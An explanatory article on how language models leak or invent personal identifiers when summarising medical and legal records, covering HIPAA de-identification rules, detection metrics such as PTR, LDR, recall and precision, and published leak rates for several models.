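# Whether language models invent or leak personal identifiers when they summarise or rewrite sensitive documents

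## What counts as an identifier, and how does one get into a model's output?

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue or rework the text it is given. Doctors and lawyers use these models to shorten long records, and researchers use them to reword records so that others can read them. Medical and legal records are full of names, dates and addresses, which the model handles like any other words. It can therefore repeat a name it was instructed to leave out. It can also write a name, date or place that the record never contained.

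Here is an invented clinic note. Someone has blanked out most of the details that would identify the patient but missed her surname.

> Ms Calloway came to clinic on ___ with three weeks of wheezing at night. Known asthma, well controlled until now. Lives in ___, works as a cable-car operator. Started inhaled budesonide. Next of kin: ___. Review in six weeks.

Suppose the clinic asks a model for a one-sentence summary that does not identify the patient, and four attempts each fail in a different way.

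### Four routes

An identifier is a piece of text that points to a particular person, such as a name, full date, address or record number. A *copied identifier* is one that also appears in the source document, the record that the model has to summarise. In the summary "Ms Calloway has started inhaled budesonide for worsening asthma", the surname is a copied identifier. Including it harms the patient, because anyone who reads the summary learns that she has asthma. *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?* (Hughes, Ma and Aletras, 2024) includes an example from a test on refugee cases with fictitious identities. DeepSeek-Chat listed the personal details it had removed, and the list included the person's age and first name.

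The model wrote, "A woman seen on 12 March 2024 has started treatment for asthma", but the note has a blank where the date was, and nothing else in it points to March or to 2024. The model made up the date, so it is an *invented identifier*. It reveals nothing about Ms Calloway, but it falsifies her record, and a doctor who relies on it will count the six weeks to her review from the wrong day. In *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025) found a made-up age when they asked several freely downloadable models to summarise a real hospital report on a man with oesophageal cancer. The report gives no age, but the summary from Qwen2.5, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, describes him as a "45-year-old male". In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025) similarly note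 that made-up text may not directly help anyone to identify a patient but can damage the integrity of the document.

A *reconstructed identifier* is one that was removed from a document but that the model correctly infers from the remaining text. For example, a note might say that a cable-car operator has started treatment for asthma, with the city removed. If the model writes "A San Francisco cable-car operator has started treatment for asthma", it has undone the redaction by inferring the city from the job. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pregnant patient who loves dressage. Even without her birth date and postcode, a reader can infer that she is an adult woman and guess that she lives somewhere affluent.

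Suppose a summary reads "Patient with asthma, next of kin Joan Petrie, 415-555-0148", and this name and number appeared side by side in a document in the model's training data. They are then a *recalled identifier*, one that the model reproduces from that data. The summary exposes Joan Petrie, who has nothing to do with the case, and gives Ms Calloway the wrong next of kin. A recalled identifier looks the same as an invented one, and telling them apart requires a search of the training data. Hughes and colleagues had this problem with a version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B that they had trained further for private summaries. It produced part of a hospital record, with a name, a unit number and a date of birth, that was not in their training examples. They could not tell whether the model had invented the record or seen it in its earlier training.

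Two fields of research have studied these faults, and they classify them differently. One studies hallucination, the usual word for output that is false or unsupported. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper on medical notes, repeats the standard division into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source lacks. Invented, reconstructed and recalled identifiers would normally all count as extrinsic, while a copied identifier is not a hallucination, since it is faithful to the source.

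Privacy research has the opposite gap. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sort privacy incidents into five kinds, three of which roughly match the recalled, copied and reconstructed routes. None covers invented identifiers, which is reasonable because a made-up name isn't anyone's private information. They also surveyed 1,322 privacy papers from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt either with memorised training data or with protecting users' chats from direct exposure. The remaining 8% covered leakage from material supplied to the model, inference of hidden attributes and one other topic. This is partly why the evidence on copied and reconstructed identifiers is so recent.

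### How a model writes a sentence

All four faults come out of one process. A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words; an unusual surname may take two or three. Its vocabulary typically runs to tens of thousands of tokens or more, enough to spell any name. To write a summary, the model takes in the instruction, the source document and whatever it has written so far, and from these it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

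*p*(next token | instruction, source document, summary so far)

The software picks one token, usually one of the most probable, adds it to the summary and runs the calculation again. It repeats this until it picks the token that means "stop".

Suppose a summary has reached the words "A woman seen on". In the text from which models learn, a day or a date nearly always follows those words, but the note has only a blank there. The probabilities of the possible next words must still add up to one, so plausible dates may receive a good part of the total, and once the model has written "12", a month becomes the likely continuation. No step in the calculation checks whether "12 March" occurs in the note. The source document makes its own words more probable, strongly so in a good model, but does not rule out others. Similarly, an instruction to leave out names is more input text, which lowers the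 probability of "Calloway" without ruling it out. A developer can add a filter, separate from the model, that blocks certain words or checks the finished text.

Hughes and colleagues describe abstractive summarisation, the kind at issue here, as rephrasing the original in a shorter form. The freedom to use words that aren't in the source is useful because a program without it could not turn "budesonide" into "a steroid inhaler", which is what a patient needs to read. The same freedom also allows a model to add "San Francisco".

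Training can make a model more likely to invent facts. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, point out that medical datasets often hold only part of what the doctor knew. The doctor's summary then mentions facts that are missing from the paired note, and a model trained on such pairs learns to add facts that its source doesn't contain.

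### Direct and indirect identifiers

A surname or a record number identifies a person more or less by itself. An *indirect identifier* is a detail, such as age, neighbourhood, occupation or a rare diagnosis, that identifies no one alone but can identify someone when combined with others. For example, many women have asthma, but if a woman operates a cable car and her asthma has recently become troublesome, her colleagues would recognise her at once from those details.

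According to guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code single out about 0.04% of US residents, while full date of birth, sex and the five-digit ZIP code single out more than half. Jiang and colleagues cite an older estimate of over 87% for the second combination. The guidance adds that identifying a person who has been singled out also requires a list with names on it, such as a voter register, and a way to match that list to the data.

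Indirect identifiers are common in hospital notes even after names are removed. In *Beyond De-Identification* (Baroud, Raithel and colleagues, 2025), two people marked 6,199 of them in 100 discharge summaries that no longer contained direct identifiers, or about 62 per summary. Nearly two thirds were expressions of time or age, such as "postoperative day number 5", and most of the rest named wards or medical teams, so the total makes the risk look greater than it is. The more revealing ones were rarer: 99 descriptions of accidents, behaviour and other circumstances, and 59 mentions of work, insurance, social status or criminal history. These are also harder to find. *DP-IPI* (2026), which proposes a way of rewriting such details, attributes this to their rarity and varied phrasing.

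### What the law asks for

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) covers *protected health information* (PHI), which is health information linked to an identifiable person. A person's name is PHI on a clinic's bill but not in a phone book. The law lets hospitals share records freely after *de-identification*, the removal or replacement of identifiers, and it allows two methods for doing this.

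Safe Harbor is a list. The hospital must remove 18 categories of identifier relating to the patient and to the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

- names;
- places smaller than a state, except the first three ZIP digits where the area they cover has more than 20,000 people;
- all parts of dates except the year, and any age over 89;
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses;
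- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers;
- vehicle and device identifiers;
- web addresses and IP addresses;
- biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs;
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient. HHS gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as "former president of the State University", where deleting the name would not be enough. The cable car detail about Ms Calloway is less clear-cut. Occupations are not on the list, so whether the detail can stay depends on how few people fit the description and on what the clinic knows.

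Expert Determination relies on an expert's judgement instead of the list. A person with suitable statistical training must conclude that the risk of identification by the expected recipient is "very small" and document the reasoning. HHS sets no numerical threshold because the risk depends on who receives the data and what else they can look up. According to the guidance, neither method brings the risk to zero.

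Safe Harbor's list of identifiers doesn't include sex or race, so a leak rate that counts them is not a rate of HIPAA violations. Hughes and colleagues count names, dates and times, locations, gender and race as leaks. Their human annotators marked a summary beginning "She presented with sudden-onset severe headache" because the pronoun reveals the patient's gender. The study's examples of leaks also include "a 43-year-old female patient". Safe Harbor permits both phrases. The stricter count is defensible, though, because sex can help identify a patient when combined with a birth date and a ZIP code.

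Staff names raise a similar difficulty. HIPAA does not require hospitals to remove them, but Kuo and colleagues counted them as identifiers in 3,650 British hospital records. Of the 6,901 names in those records, 31 belonged to patients.

European law has no list like HIPAA's. The General Data Protection Regulation, as Kuo and colleagues summarise it, defines personal data as any information that relates to an identified or identifiable individual, including indirect identifiers wherever they make someone identifiable. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) therefore describes removing the identifiers on the HIPAA list as de-identification rather than anonymisation, because anonymisation would also have to deal with indirect identifiers, and no fixed set of categories can capture them all.

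### The MIMIC notes and their blanks

Real hospital notes are hard to obtain, so many experiments rely on one source, the MIMIC databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes the current collection of 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and 2.3 million radiology reports. A set of rules and a neural network each searched the notes for PHI, and the team put three underscores in place of anything either one flagged. In earlier work the method had caught 99.9% of identifiers in radiology reports, and a manual review of discharge summaries found none remaining. Researchers must complete training and sign an agreement before they can open the files.

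The result resembles the clinic note above, but with more blanks. Hegselmann and colleagues counted an average of 67.5 blanks in notes of about 2,089 words, or one every 31 words.

A model cannot copy a name that has been blanked out, so Hughes and colleagues had to put names back. For each document, a program generated a fictitious person with a name, age, gender, race, birth date, birthplace and home, and OpenAI's model GPT-4o worked these details into the text. Experiments that leave the blanks in place can still test for invention, but a blank can prompt the model to fill it in a way that an ordinary note with the real date does not. The rate of invention on MIMIC may therefore differ from the rate on a hospital's intact records. Outside researchers also cannot check a filled blank against the real value, so they cannot tell whether the man Qwen2.5 described as 45 was in fact 45.

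### Two uses with opposite demands

Whether an identifier in the output is a fault depends on who will read it. A summary for the care team, or a letter to the patient, is supposed to contain identifiers. A nurse needs to know whose asthma this is and when the review is due, so leaving out Ms Calloway's name would be a mistake. The care team cannot tolerate a wrong name or date, whether the model invented it or recalled it from someone else's file. Even a correct reconstruction is awkward, because the reader cannot tell that the model inferred it.

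A text for release goes to people outside the patient's care, such as researchers who study treatment outcomes, or, for legal documents, to scholars who read redacted judgments. In such a text, the true name is the worst thing the model can write. A false name does less damage to privacy, and some de-identification systems deliberately insert realistic false identifiers, called surrogates. But an unplanned false date can still spoil a study of how long patients waited for treatment.

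The experiments divide the same way. Das and colleagues, like Hegselmann and colleagues, had models write to patients about their hospital stays and looked for unsupported facts. Hughes and colleagues had models write text for release and looked mainly for real identifiers left in it. A model could do well on either test and badly on the other, most simply by deleting every name and date.

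## How are leaked and invented identifiers detected and counted?

Researchers measure leaks by identifying the personal identifiers in the source document and searching for them in the model's output. They measure invention by checking whether each identifier in the output appears in the source. Both methods produce errors, which are sometimes large enough to double a reported rate or change which of two models looks safer.

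### Counting copied identifiers

Hughes and colleagues use two measures of leakage. The *Private Token Ratio* (PTR) is the share of a source document's identifying words that reappear in the output. The *Leaked Documents Ratio* (LDR) is the share of documents whose output contains at least one copied identifier.

PTR = identifying words that reappear in the output ÷ identifying words in the source document

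LDR = documents whose output contains a copied identifier ÷ all documents

Suppose two models each summarise the same 100 records, and each record contains 20 identifying words, or 2,000 in all. Model A leaks one word in each of 40 summaries. Model B leaks all 20 words in each of two summaries. Both leak 40 of the 2,000 words, so both have a PTR of 2%, but model A's LDR is 40% and model B's is 2%.

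Which model is worse depends on which words each one leaked. If model A's 40 words are surnames, it has exposed 40 patients. If they are all "female", it may have exposed nobody, while model B has exposed two people. Neither ratio weights a surname more heavily than a patient's sex, so a reader needs both ratios and a breakdown by type of identifier. The ratios also diverge in real results. In two of the settings that Hughes and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-Chat had almost the same PTR (1.85% and 1.89%) but LDRs of 47% and 62%.

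LDR also rises with the length of the record. If each of *n* identifying words leaks independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one leaks is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At *p* = 2%, this gives 33% for a record with 20 identifying words and 74% for one with 67, about the number of blanks in an average MIMIC note. A model can therefore look twice as leaky on long hospital notes as on short letters, even if its leak rate per word is the same.

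Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) use a similar pair of measures for answers to medical questions in *MEDPRIV-BENCH*. They count leaked facts, such as a patient living in a car, instead of words, because a model can reveal a fact without using the record's wording. Their fact-level rate divides the number of leaked facts by the number of sensitive facts they planted in the test set. Their instance-level rate is the share of answers that reveal at least one sensitive fact.

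### Counting identifiers that the source lacks

An invented name changes none of these numbers, because all of them start from what the source contains. Suppose a model C summarises the same 100 records, copies no identifying word, and writes "Dr Okafor" in every summary, although no Dr Okafor appears in any record. Its PTR and LDR are both zero, a perfect score. A measure that registers the error has to start from the output:

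unsupported share = identifiers in the output that are missing from the source document ÷ all identifiers in the output

| Model | What it does in 100 summaries | PTR | LDR | Unsupported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leaks one word in each of 40 | 2% | 40% | 0% |
| B | Leaks all 20 words in each of two | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| C | Adds one false name to each | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The unsupported share suits summaries for the care team but can mislead for text meant for release. A model that leaves ten real names in a document and adds a false one scores 9%, while a model that removes all ten and adds a false one scores 100%. For text meant for release, the share of outputs with at least one unsupported identifier is easier to interpret.

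Comparing a summary with its source also requires rules for what counts as a match. "12 March" and "03/12" may be the same date. If a note says that a patient had surgery on 3 May and developed a fever five days later, a summary that dates the fever to 8 May is correct, but a strict search will not find "8 May" in the note. If a summary calls Ms Calloway by her next of kin's name, the error is not counted because that name appears in the source.

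"Missing from the source" covers invented, reconstructed and recalled identifiers alike, so the count alone does not separate them.

### Recall, precision and what they do to a leak rate

Researchers describe a detector's accuracy by its recall and precision. *Recall*, which medical papers often call sensitivity, is the share of identifiers in a text that the detector finds. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are actually identifiers.

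recall = true finds ÷ (true finds + misses)

precision = true finds ÷ (true finds + false alarms)

Say a record contains 20 identifiers, and a tool flags 25 pieces of text, 18 of them correctly. Its recall is 18/20, or 90%, and its precision is 18/25, or 72%. Many papers combine the two into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here comes to 80%. F1 treats a missed name and a wrongly flagged drug as equally bad, but in medical records they rarely are.

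The number of identifiers a tool reports equals the true number multiplied by recall and divided by precision. The tool just described would report 40 leaked words as 50. When recall and precision are equal, misses and false alarms cancel out, and the total is right even though some of the items counted are wrong.

Detector errors affect LDR differently. If a detector misses one leaked word in five, model A's LDR drops from 40% to about 32%, because each of its leaky summaries contains only one leaked word. Model B's stays at 2%, because the detector would have to miss all 20 leaked words in a summary to miss the leak. One false alarm per summary raises any model's LDR to 100%.

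Papers also differ on what counts as finding an identifier. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, counts an identifier as found if the tool detects any part of it. By that standard Philter, an older program built on rules and dictionaries, found 99.4% of the identifiers in a set of discharge summaries, but it covered only 83.3% of their characters. A reader may still be able to recognise a surname from the part left uncovered.

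### Text search and entity recognisers

Plain text search is the simplest way to detect identifiers, and it works when researchers planted them and so know them all. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, used it to check whether any known identifiers remained in a redacted note. They point out that it can miscount a word such as "May", which can be a name or a month. It also misses anything reworded, such as a birth date that the model has turned into an age, and it can't be used to find invented names because researchers don't know them in advance.

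An entity recogniser marks names, places, dates and similar items in a text, using patterns, word lists, a trained neural network or a mixture. Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, combines several of these. Burkin tested it on intensive-care nursing notes together with a recogniser trained on clinical text. With every component on, the system found 89.7% of identifiers at a precision of 4.9%, or about 19 false alarms for each real identifier it found. Switching off the general-purpose recogniser and the ones for web addresses and US licence numbers lowered recall by two points and raised precision to 55%.

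Palacios and colleagues had the same trouble with spaCy, a widely used general recogniser, because it labelled drugs, diagnoses and parts of the body as entities. These errors seriously distort a count of unsupported identifiers. A summary that correctly gives budesonide's brand name, Pulmicort, could be counted as having invented a person.

In late 2026, Burkin scored five openly available tools and his own toolkit, DeidSharp, with the same program. DeidSharp's main detector is Gemma 4, a language model from Google that runs on a single graphics card inside the hospital. The nursing notes contained 889 identifiers and the discharge summaries 29,023.

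| Tool | Nursing notes: recall / precision | Discharge summaries: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| deid (rules and word lists) | 97.3% / 72.6% | 92.1% / 95.8% |
| Philter (rules and word lists) | 91.5% / 6.7% | 99.4% / 72.5% |
| Stanford/Penn (trained on clinical text) | 96.1% / 63.6% | 73.8% / 98.3% |
| GLiNER (general neural recogniser) | 76.8% / 11.1% | 61.7% / 56.7% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.9% / 59.2% | 28.8% / 96.4% |
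| DeidSharp, set for precision | 96.5% / 83.2% | 94.0% / 99.3% |
| DeidSharp, set for recall | 98.9% / 54.3% | 95.3% / 95.9% |

How much a tool's score varies between datasets matters as much as its rank. GLiNER found 99.2% of the identifiers in a third set, made of short synthetic search queries, but only 61.7% in the discharge summaries, so a good score on tidy artificial text is weak evidence that a tool will work well on hospital notes.

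The discharge summaries are also partly artificial. They are MIMIC notes whose blanks Burkin's program filled with fictitious details. When its rules could not tell what a blank had stood for, the program inserted a name, and these names make up 44% of the identifiers. Stanford/Penn found 41% of them and over 99% of the other identifiers. The comparison favours Burkin's own tool, DeidSharp, because he developed it on other notes from the same two collections, while the rival tools ran untuned. deid had a similar advantage on the nursing notes because its makers built it on them.

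### A language model as detector

A researcher can also ask a language model to list or mask the identifiers in a text. Palacios and colleagues tried eight models on 100 notes from the children's cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital. With a prompt that listed the 18 Safe Harbor categories, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 96.0% recall and 88.3% precision. Stanford's purpose-built system, TiDE, reached 75.9% recall, but it ran without the list of each patient's known details that it normally uses. The models' lead was largest on identifiers in unusual formats, such as pager codes and internal extensions, which a person recognises from the surrounding words.

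Results depend heavily on the model and the prompt. DeepSeek V3.2 found 98.3% of identifiers, more than Sonnet, but raised 2,264 false alarms compared with Sonnet's 679. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B had a precision of 20% with the basic prompt and 92% with a longer one that named local identifiers and gave examples of text to leave alone. The team wrote the longer prompt after studying errors on the same notes, so the gain may be smaller on other notes.

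Detection also depends on whether the model is asked to find identifiers or to confirm them. Burkin had Gemma 4 list the identifiers in the nursing notes, and its list combined with some fixed patterns gave a recall of about 96%. He then showed the same model its own findings and asked which were real. It rejected a quarter of the true ones, so recall fell to 71%, while precision rose by only three points. A study that has a model "double-check" suspected leaks may therefore report far fewer leaks than there are.

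A language model can also list identifiers that aren't in the text it is checking. Burkin's program searches the note for each listed item and discards any it can't find. Models overlook other identifiers because they are so ordinary. Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4o as their detector, and both it and Presidio missed gendered pronouns, which the study counts as leaks.

These accuracy figures for tools and models come from notes, not model-written summaries. Names should be easier to find in summaries, which have fewer abbreviations and cleaner sentences, but neither Burkin nor Palacios and colleagues tested that.

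### Inference models

Text search and recognisers are poor at detecting facts that a model leaks in new words. A natural language inference model can detect these leaks because it judges whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Guan and colleagues used the tested model's answer as the premise and each planted fact as the hypothesis. If the answer implies "the patient is homeless", the fact has leaked, whether or not the word "homeless" appears.

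The judge is a version of RoBERTa, a fairly small language model from 2019, trained further on 1,113 example answers. GPT-5.2 wrote the half that contained leaks by adding a given fact to a safe answer. On 279 held-out examples of the same kind, the judge scored an F1 of 98.9%.

The team then compared the judge with nursing research students, two of whom marked the leaks in each of 350 answers from seven language models. The judge had an F1 of 75.3% and a sensitivity of 90.7% against the students' marks. This implies a precision of roughly 64%, meaning that about one in three of the answers it flagged contained no leak in the students' view. The two students reading an answer agreed only 85% of the time on whether it leaked anything, so their marks were an imperfect standard too.

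The leak rate for those 350 answers was 47% when measured by the students, 32% by RoBERTa without the extra training, and 64% by the trained judge. Guan and colleagues defend the high figure by arguing that a privacy filter should err towards flagging. That makes sense for a filter that holds back suspicious answers, but it makes the measured leak rate a third too high.

The judge's error also varied by model, which is a bigger problem when comparing models. The students found leaks in 41% of answers from each of GPT-5-nano and Qwen 3.6, but the judge found them in 28% of GPT-5-nano's answers and 80% of Qwen's. GPT-5-nano wrote the longest answers, averaging 652 words, and the judge's sensitivity on them fell to 57.8%. RoBERTa can read only 512 tokens at once, so the program splits long answers into overlapping pieces and checks each separately. It can therefore miss a fact that is revealed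 only by combining two distant passages.

Because the judge checks a fixed list of facts, it cannot detect an invented name. A researcher could reverse the test by using the source document as the premise and each identifier in the summary as a hypothesis, then counting the identifiers that the source does not imply. But the source is usually far longer than the answer, so the limit on length would be a bigger problem.

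### Text similarity

Some researchers compare the whole output with a reference text. BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, measures how many short word sequences the two texts share; Hughes and colleagues used it as a text filter. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

Similarity scores and edit distance can show that a rewritten record has gained or lost text, but not whether the change names anyone. If a model copies a note and changes "Calloway" to "Galloway", the edit distance is one, although the note now names a different person. If it changes "three weeks of wheezing at night" to "wheezing at night for three weeks", the distance is much larger, although no identifier has changed. A summary differs from its source almost everywhere by design, so similarity is more useful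 for redacted copies, where any added text is suspicious and someone can read it.

Similarity to a doctor's own summary also doesn't mean that a summary is accurate. Hegselmann and colleagues scored patient summaries with ROUGE, a metric related to BLEU, and an older summarisation model, LED, got 43.8 while GPT-4 without examples got 38.3. But two medical experts who rated the summaries for consistency with the hospital's notes rated GPT-4's clearly higher.

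### How well did automatic tools find unsupported names?

In the same 2024 study, Hegselmann and colleagues tested detectors on the harder task of finding statements that the source does not support. Two final-year medical students working in a hospital had marked every unsupported statement in 100 summaries written by doctors and 100 written by models, and sorted the statements by type, including "name". Each summary took them 12 to 18 minutes.

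The team tried two tools. MedCat recognises medical terms and links them to a standard vocabulary, and the program flagged every term that appeared in the summary but not in the source. The team also gave GPT-4 the source, the summary and the students' instructions, and asked it to put tags around the errors.

| Recall for unsupported names | MedCat | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 doctor-written summaries (18 names) | 2.8% | 8.3% to 11.1% |
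| 100 model-written summaries (5 names) | 0% | 40% to 50% |

The two figures for GPT-4 come from prompts with and without a request to state the type of error. All of these percentages are based on very few cases. Partial matches earned half credit, so MedCat's 2.8% is one partial match among 18 names, and GPT-4's 50% is a score of 2.5 out of five names. "Name" also included hospital departments and care homes.

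MedCat's failure is unsurprising because a medical vocabulary doesn't list doctors or care homes. GPT-4's low recall is more informative. Across all error types, its best prompt found about 21% of the errors in each set of summaries, and most of its flags were false alarms, with a precision of 20% on the doctor-written summaries and 13% on the model-written ones. It found none of the dozen unsupported locations in the model-written summaries.

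These results come from the 2023 and 2024 versions of GPT-4, and models have improved a great deal since. The 2026 tests by Burkin and by Palacios and colleagues measured a different task, finding identifiers whether or not a source supports them, so their recall of 95% or more can't replace the figures above. They do suggest a better method, in which a current model lists the names, dates and places in the summary and an ordinary program looks each one up in the source. GPT-4 had to do both jobs while also judging every other kind of statement. With the work divided, a person would need to check only the identifiers that the program could not match.

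### Human labels miss identifiers too

Every recall figure depends on people having already marked all the real identifiers. Palacios and colleagues found that their three trained annotators, who marked 5,322 identifiers in the 100 cancer notes, had missed some. The language models masked 414 items that the annotators had left unmarked, and the scoring program counted these as false alarms.

A physician on the team reviewed 49 of them, covering 22 different terms, and judged all 49 to be real identifiers. The terms included the hospital's abbreviation "TCH", operating room codes, and a building name, Mark Wallace Tower. Staff see such terms all day and may stop noticing that they reveal where a patient was treated.

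The team then marked those 22 terms wherever they occurred in the ten notes with the most disagreement, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. Recall for Sonnet 4.6 with the basic prompt fell from 97.2% to 84.7% on those notes because the correct total had risen to 1,758, while the number the model had masked was still about 1,490. Recall was 98.1% with the prompt that named local identifiers and warned against masking too much. The basic prompt had the higher F1 on the original labels for all 100 notes, but not on the corrected ten notes.

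The team chose those ten notes because they looked worst, and the suspicious items came from the models under test, so a typical set of labels probably has smaller gaps. The other 365 items remain unreviewed. Such gaps still distort both measures, because finding an unmarked identifier lowers a tool's precision, while missing it carries no penalty. The reference labels for Burkin's discharge summaries have a similar weakness. They include only the identifiers that MIMIC's own de-identification caught, so no tool is penalised for missing the others.

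### How many clean outputs are enough?

Suppose a clinic checks 50 summaries by hand and finds no invented name. If the model invents a name in a share *p* of all its summaries, the chance that *n* randomly chosen summaries are all clean is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

By convention, statisticians treat a value of *p* as ruled out if it would produce such a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate still possible is therefore the *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

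*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate after 50 clean summaries is 3/50, or 6%, so the model could still be inventing a name in about one summary in 17. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000, the clinic would need about 3,000 summaries with no failures.

Many published tests are far smaller than that. In Hegselmann and colleagues' study, GPT-4, when given no examples, wrote no unsupported names in 20 summaries, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 15%. Burkin applies the rule to his own data. He read 100 of the blanks that his classification rules could not classify, and all had stood for names, so up to 3% of such blanks may have stood for something else.

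The rule assumes that the checker catches every failure. If it catches only a share *r* of them, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *r*). At the 57.8% sensitivity that the RoBERTa judge had on long answers, the bound for 50 outputs with no detected failures would be about 10%.

It also assumes that the outputs are independent. Fifty summaries of one patient's notes, or of notes from a single template, give the clinic much less information than 50 summaries of different patients from different wards. Burkin calculated the uncertainty in his results by resampling whole patients instead of single notes, because one patient's notes share the same names and dates.

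## How often do summaries repeat identifiers they were told to leave out?

Summaries often repeat personal details that the instructions ruled out, though more often the patient's sex than a name. Most of the evidence comes from an experiment by Hughes and colleagues, published in its final version in November 2025. Even with an explicit instruction to leave identifiers out, the best of their six models repeated at least one in 47% of its summaries of hospital notes. When they compared three of the models with doctors on 74 of those notes, at most 2% of names reappeared.

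### Six models and six prompts

Hughes and colleagues put their fictitious identities into two anonymised collections, MIMIC hospital notes and AsyLex refugee cases. The invented patients were American, and the refugees came from countries that many asylum seekers leave. Presidio detected an average of 61 identifiers per hospital note and 13 per refugee case.

The six models all date from 2024. They were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat, two sizes of Meta's Llama (8 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion). Each model summarised the documents in six ways:

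- **Plain:** the prompt asks for a summary and does not mention privacy.
- **Instruction:** the prompt adds a list of things not to reveal, namely ages, dates, places, the names of the patient and relatives, and gender, including pronouns.
- **Examples:** the prompt also contains sample summaries without identifiers.
- **Anonymise first:** the model removes the identifiers from the whole document and then summarises the result.
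- **Anonymise last:** the model summarises the document and then removes the identifiers from the summary.
- **Step by step:** the model first answers questions about the document, such as whether it mentions any names or places. It then writes a summary from the document, its own answers and the privacy instruction.

GPT-4o then searched the summaries for leaks. The tables below list the PTR (identifying words leaked) first and the LDR (summaries with a leak) second.

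| Hospital notes (PTR / LDR, %) | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3 70B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13.4 / >99 | 19.9 / >99 | 16.1 / 92 | 17.7 / 89 | 15.8 / >99 | 25.9 / 89 |
| Instruction | 1.9 / 47 | 3.0 / 71 | 14.2 / 90 | 17.6 / 89 | 6.7 / 94 | 22.5 / 91 |
| Examples | 1.9 / 62 | 3.8 / 74 | 14.2 / 90 | 20.5 / 98 | 3.7 / 87 | 21.6 / >99 |
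| Anonymise first | 3.5 / 88 | 4.1 / 84 | 4.3 / 71 | 14.1 / 95 | 6.1 / 86 | 13.4 / 84 |
| Anonymise last | 2.3 / 72 | 3.7 / 75 | 9.0 / 84 | 9.7 / 87 | 10.2 / 99 | 11.2 / 73 |
| Step by step | 3.2 / 84 | 5.6 / 83 | 2.7 / 57 | 13.0 / 99 | 8.6 / 81 | 35.0 / 90 |

| Refugee cases (PTR / LDR, %) | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3 70B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
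| Plain | 18.7 / 86 | 15.7 / 89 | 15.6 / 76 | 19.7 / 89 | 14.6 / 89 | 20.5 / 89 |
| Instruction | 1.8 / 66 | 7.8 / 86 | 12.9 / 71 | 21.7 / 88 | 9.9 / 88 | 26.3 / 90 |
| Examples | 1.9 / 46 | 6.1 / 82 | 11.8 / 54 | 20.9 / 88 | 7.8 / 86 | 26.3 / 90 |
| Anonymise first | 3.1 / 43 | 4.0 / 70 | 1.5 / 24 | 9.9 / 74 | 6.0 / 89 | 7.0 / 84 |
| Anonymise last | 2.0 / 21 | 3.1 / 67 | 0.6 / 25 | 9.9 / 74 | 6.0 / 79 | 6.3 / 73 |
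| Step by step | 3.6 / 67 | 7.0 / 84 | 2.1 / 34 | 12.7 / 87 | 6.7 / 83 | 20.9 / 90 |

The privacy instruction cut leaks substantially in some models and not at all in others. On hospital notes, it reduced DeepSeek-Chat's PTR from 13.4% to 1.9% and GPT-4o's from 19.9% to 3.0%, but made no difference to Llama-3.1 8B. On refugee cases, the two smallest models leaked slightly more with the instruction than without it.

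### Anonymising before or after

Hughes and colleagues favour summarising first and anonymising last, which left DeepSeek-Chat with a PTR of about 2% on both kinds of document. Anonymising last leaked a smaller share of identifying words than anonymising first in eight of the 12 combinations of model and document type. A likely reason is that a summary contains only a few identifiers to find, whereas a hospital note contains dozens. When the model anonymises first, it then summarises with a prompt that no longer mentions privacy, so it can copy any identifiers it missed.

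Adding an anonymisation step, whether before or after summarising, did not beat the simple instruction for the two strongest models on hospital notes. DeepSeek-Chat leaked in 47% of summaries with the instruction and in 72% when it anonymised last. The extra step helped the weaker models, roughly halving the PTR of Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It also helped DeepSeek-Chat on refugee cases, where its LDR fell from 66% to 21%. A hospital can't assume from these results that one order is safer, so it would have to test its own model on its own documents.

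The paper concludes that examples in the prompt increase leakage, but its tables support this only for hospital notes, where the LDR rose for five of the six models. On refugee cases, the LDR fell for four models and stayed the same for two. The paper also reports a 2% increase in PTR for DeepSeek-Chat, but this is a relative increase, from 1.85% to 1.89%.

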